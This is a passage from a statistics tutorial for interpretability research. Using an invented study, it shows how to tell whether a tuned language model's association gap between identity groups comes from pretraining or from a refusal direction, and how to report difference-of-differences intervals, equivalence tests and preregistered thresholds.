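| Association score, base model | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 (0.16 to 0.44) |
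| Association score, tuned model | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 (0.46 to 0.74) |
| Association score, tuned model, refusal signal removed | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.32 (0.18 to 0.46) |
| Probe accuracy on held-out groups, tuned model | 86% | 87% | −1 point (−5 to 3) |

The model refused 12 sentences with group A's name, including all four that it refused with group B's, so the other rows use the remaining 188. The refused sentences still have next-word probabilities, and including them raises the tuned model's gap only from 0.60 to 0.62, so the exclusions matter little here.

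The groups' refusal scores differ at the boundary but not at the word, so she would have missed the difference if she had looked only at the word.

She trained the probe on ten other groups to separate sentences that describe a person as dangerous from those that describe a person as harmless. The probe works about equally well for A and B, so it's unlikely that the model represents one name less clearly. The probe can't show what information the model uses, so her verdict depends on the association scores.

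Removing the refusal direction while the model runs shrinks the gap by 0.28 (0.20 to 0.36). She repeats the removal with 199 control directions built from random halves of the harmless requests, and none of them shrinks the gap as much. If the refusal direction were no different from the controls, it would have a 1 in 200 chance of ranking first. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that fewer controls can be enough, since 20 allow a result of 1 in 21, just under the usual 5 per cent threshold.

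### The tuned model's gap minus the base model's

The key comparison is a difference of differences:

(0.80 − 0.20) − (0.45 − 0.15) = 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30

In other words, tuning raised A's score by 0.35 and B's by only 0.05.

To find the uncertainty, she repeats this calculation for each scenario, using the average of its sentences. The 50 results have a standard deviation of 0.50, so

standard error = 0.50 ÷ √50 = 0.07

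95% interval = 0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.07 = 0.16 to 0.44

Both models processed the same sentences, so some of the variation between scenarios cancels out. If she had ignored this pairing and combined the standard errors of the two gaps, she would have got √(0.07² + 0.07²), or 0.10.

She uses the number of scenarios (50) in the formula, not the number of sentences (188), because sentences from the same scenario tend to give similar results. Treating the sentences as independent would reduce the standard error to about 0.04 and make the result look more precise than it is. This understatement can be larger in real data. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

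The difference of differences is needed because testing each model separately can wrongly suggest that tuning created the gap. Suppose the base model's gap were 0.12 (−0.02 to 0.26) and the tuned model's 0.18 (0.04 to 0.32). Only the second is significant, but the difference between them is 0.06 (−0.08 to 0.20), which is no evidence of a change. Comparing significance in this way is a common mistake in other fields. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* (Olivier, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 studies whose titles claimed that an effect differed by sex. In 111, the researchers had tested each sex separately and compared the significance of the results. Only 48 gave appropriate evidence for the claim.

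In the invented study, all four quantities have intervals above zero, so the verdict is "both". About half of the tuned model's gap existed before tuning, and removing the refusal signal eliminates about half. The two methods could easily have disagreed, so their agreement makes the verdict more convincing.

### Why a non-significant result needs a smallest detectable difference

Suppose the difference of differences had been 0.06. Its meaning would depend on the size of the study:

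| Invented study | Standard error | 95% interval | Smallest detectable difference | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 scenarios | 0.10 | −0.14 to 0.26 | 0.28 | −0.10 to 0.22 |
| 100 scenarios | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.16 | 0.14 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

Neither result is significant. The smallest detectable difference is 2.8 times the standard error, as in the survey-simulation study by Rennard and Xypolopoulos. With 25 scenarios, she had only about an even chance of detecting a true difference of 0.20, so she can't conclude that tuning had no effect.

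With 100 scenarios, she can conclude that any effect is too small to matter. She does this with an equivalence test, which Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) recommend for such cases in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*. The researcher chooses in advance the range of differences that are too small to matter, and claims equivalence only if the whole 90 per cent interval lies inside it. The method uses a 90 per cent interval because it combines two tests at the 5 per cent level, one for each end of the range. Here the range is −0.20 to 0.20, and only the larger study's interval lies inside it.

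*Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a pilot study of how language models' stored memories change between models, has the same problem as the smaller study. It found a non-significant difference of 0.009, but could reliably detect only differences of about 0.033 or more. The paper says that it can't distinguish no effect from one too small to detect, and estimates that detecting an effect of 0.009 would take 10 to 15 times as many cases.

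The factor of 2.8 is too optimistic when the data have few independent groups. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) had only 12 teams, so it simulated the experiment 1,000 times for each possible effect size and counted how often its actual test detected the effect. A researcher with a dozen scenarios should do the same.

A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. Yahia and colleagues restored the group word's activation in the first layer and found that tuning had detectably changed the recovery only for race in two models, by less than 0.1. *Compared to What?* (2026) describes a gender effect of 0.7 per cent in Qwen3-32B as significant but practically negligible.

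### Four patterns and their verdicts

The tuned model has the same gap in all four rows of this table, so testing only that model would give the same result each time.

| Verdict (invented results) | Base gap | Tuned gap | Tuned minus base (95% interval) | Tuned gap, refusal signal removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted association | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 (−0.09 to 0.19) | 0.57 |
| Refusal signal | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.56 (0.42 to 0.70) | 0.05 |
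| Both | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 (0.16 to 0.44) | 0.32 |
| Undecided | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 (−0.10 to 0.70) | 0.32 |

For the targeted association, the difference of differences is close to zero. This comparison measures only what tuning added, and the base model already had the association. The association remains when she removes the refusal signal. The 90 per cent interval for the effect of tuning is −0.07 to 0.17, so she can rule out an effect large enough to matter.

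The base model has almost no gap for the refusal signal, and the tuned model has almost none once she removes that signal. She should report that tuning made the model more cautious about group A, not that the model considers the group threatening.

The undecided case has the same estimates as "both", but they come from only six scenarios. The tuned model's gap is clearly above zero, at 0.60 (0.20 to 1.00), but we can't tell from these data where it comes from. More scenarios would help, but more sentences about the same six would add little.

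### When two checks disagree

Suppose the gap is 0.55 in the base model and 0.60 in the tuned model, but removing the refusal signal cuts the tuned model's gap to 0.10. The comparison with the base model suggests that the gap comes from an association learned in pretraining, but the drop after removal suggests that it comes from caution, so under her rules the result is undecided.

The comparison with the base model is more trustworthy here because it leaves both models unaltered, whereas removing the refusal signal can also erase information about threat if the model stores some of it along the same direction. This holds only if the base model can do the task and hasn't already learned to refuse. She can check the first by confirming that it gives "burglar" a much higher threat score than "baker", and the second by giving it harmful requests formatted as a conversation.

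She can test this by removing the same direction from the base model. If the base model's gap falls from 0.55 to 0.09, the removal erases something that existed before the model learned to refuse, and the evidence favours the targeted association. If the gap stays near 0.55, this explanation fails and the verdict remains undecided. Either way, she should say whether she planned this test or added it after seeing the disagreement.

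The opposite disagreement is harder to resolve. Suppose the gap is 0.04 in the base model and 0.60 in the tuned model, and removing the refusal signal leaves 0.50. She should trust the base comparison, which indicates that tuning produced the gap, but the remaining 0.50 could be a new association or caution that the removal missed. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, warn that removing a component may have no effect because the model spreads the information more widely. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that other pathways can compensate for a removed one. She should therefore leave the question open until she has removed several refusal directions and tested a version of the model tuned without safety data.

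### What a paper should report

The paper *The Dead Salmons* is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond, because it didn't correct for the number of regions tested. Identity-word experiments carry the same risk. Ten words, 32 layers and two positions give 640 possible comparisons, and about 32 would be significant at the 5 per cent level by chance. Choosing the layer and position in advance avoids most of this problem.

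Numerical thresholds also need to be set in advance. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that a researcher who misses such a threshold can't quietly replace the claim with a weaker one. Zhang and colleagues, for example, wrote a plan for reducing false refusals that allowed the harmfulness of a model's answers to rise by at most 0.02. The measured rise was 0.005, but its upper bound was 0.024, so they reported that the model had missed the target.

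Readers also need enough detail to compare studies. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe two papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their methods had made the results impossible to compare. For an identity-word experiment, a paper should report:

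- the claim, including whether it concerns an association in the model or the effect of tuning, and the assumptions behind it. Lin and Liu found no dedicated section on such assumptions in any of the ten papers they audited.
- the predictions, thresholds and smallest difference that matters, with the date and place of registration. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, also asks which results would have changed the conclusion. If there was no registration, the paper should say so, as Rennard and Xypolopoulos do.
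- the exact versions of the base and tuned models, and the prompt format for each.
- all the words, neutral partners and sentences, and how each model's tokenizer splits the words.
- refusals and hedged answers for each group, and the main result with and without the excluded sentences.
- the requests, layer and token used to build the refusal direction, and the results for every control direction.
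- the scores for each group in each model, as well as the gaps between them.
- the difference of differences with its interval, its smallest detectable difference, and the number of independent scenarios as well as sentences.
- checks that failed or contradicted the verdict, and any analysis added after seeing the results.
- the code and the score for every sentence in every condition, so that a reader who disagrees with the threshold of 0.20 can apply another one.
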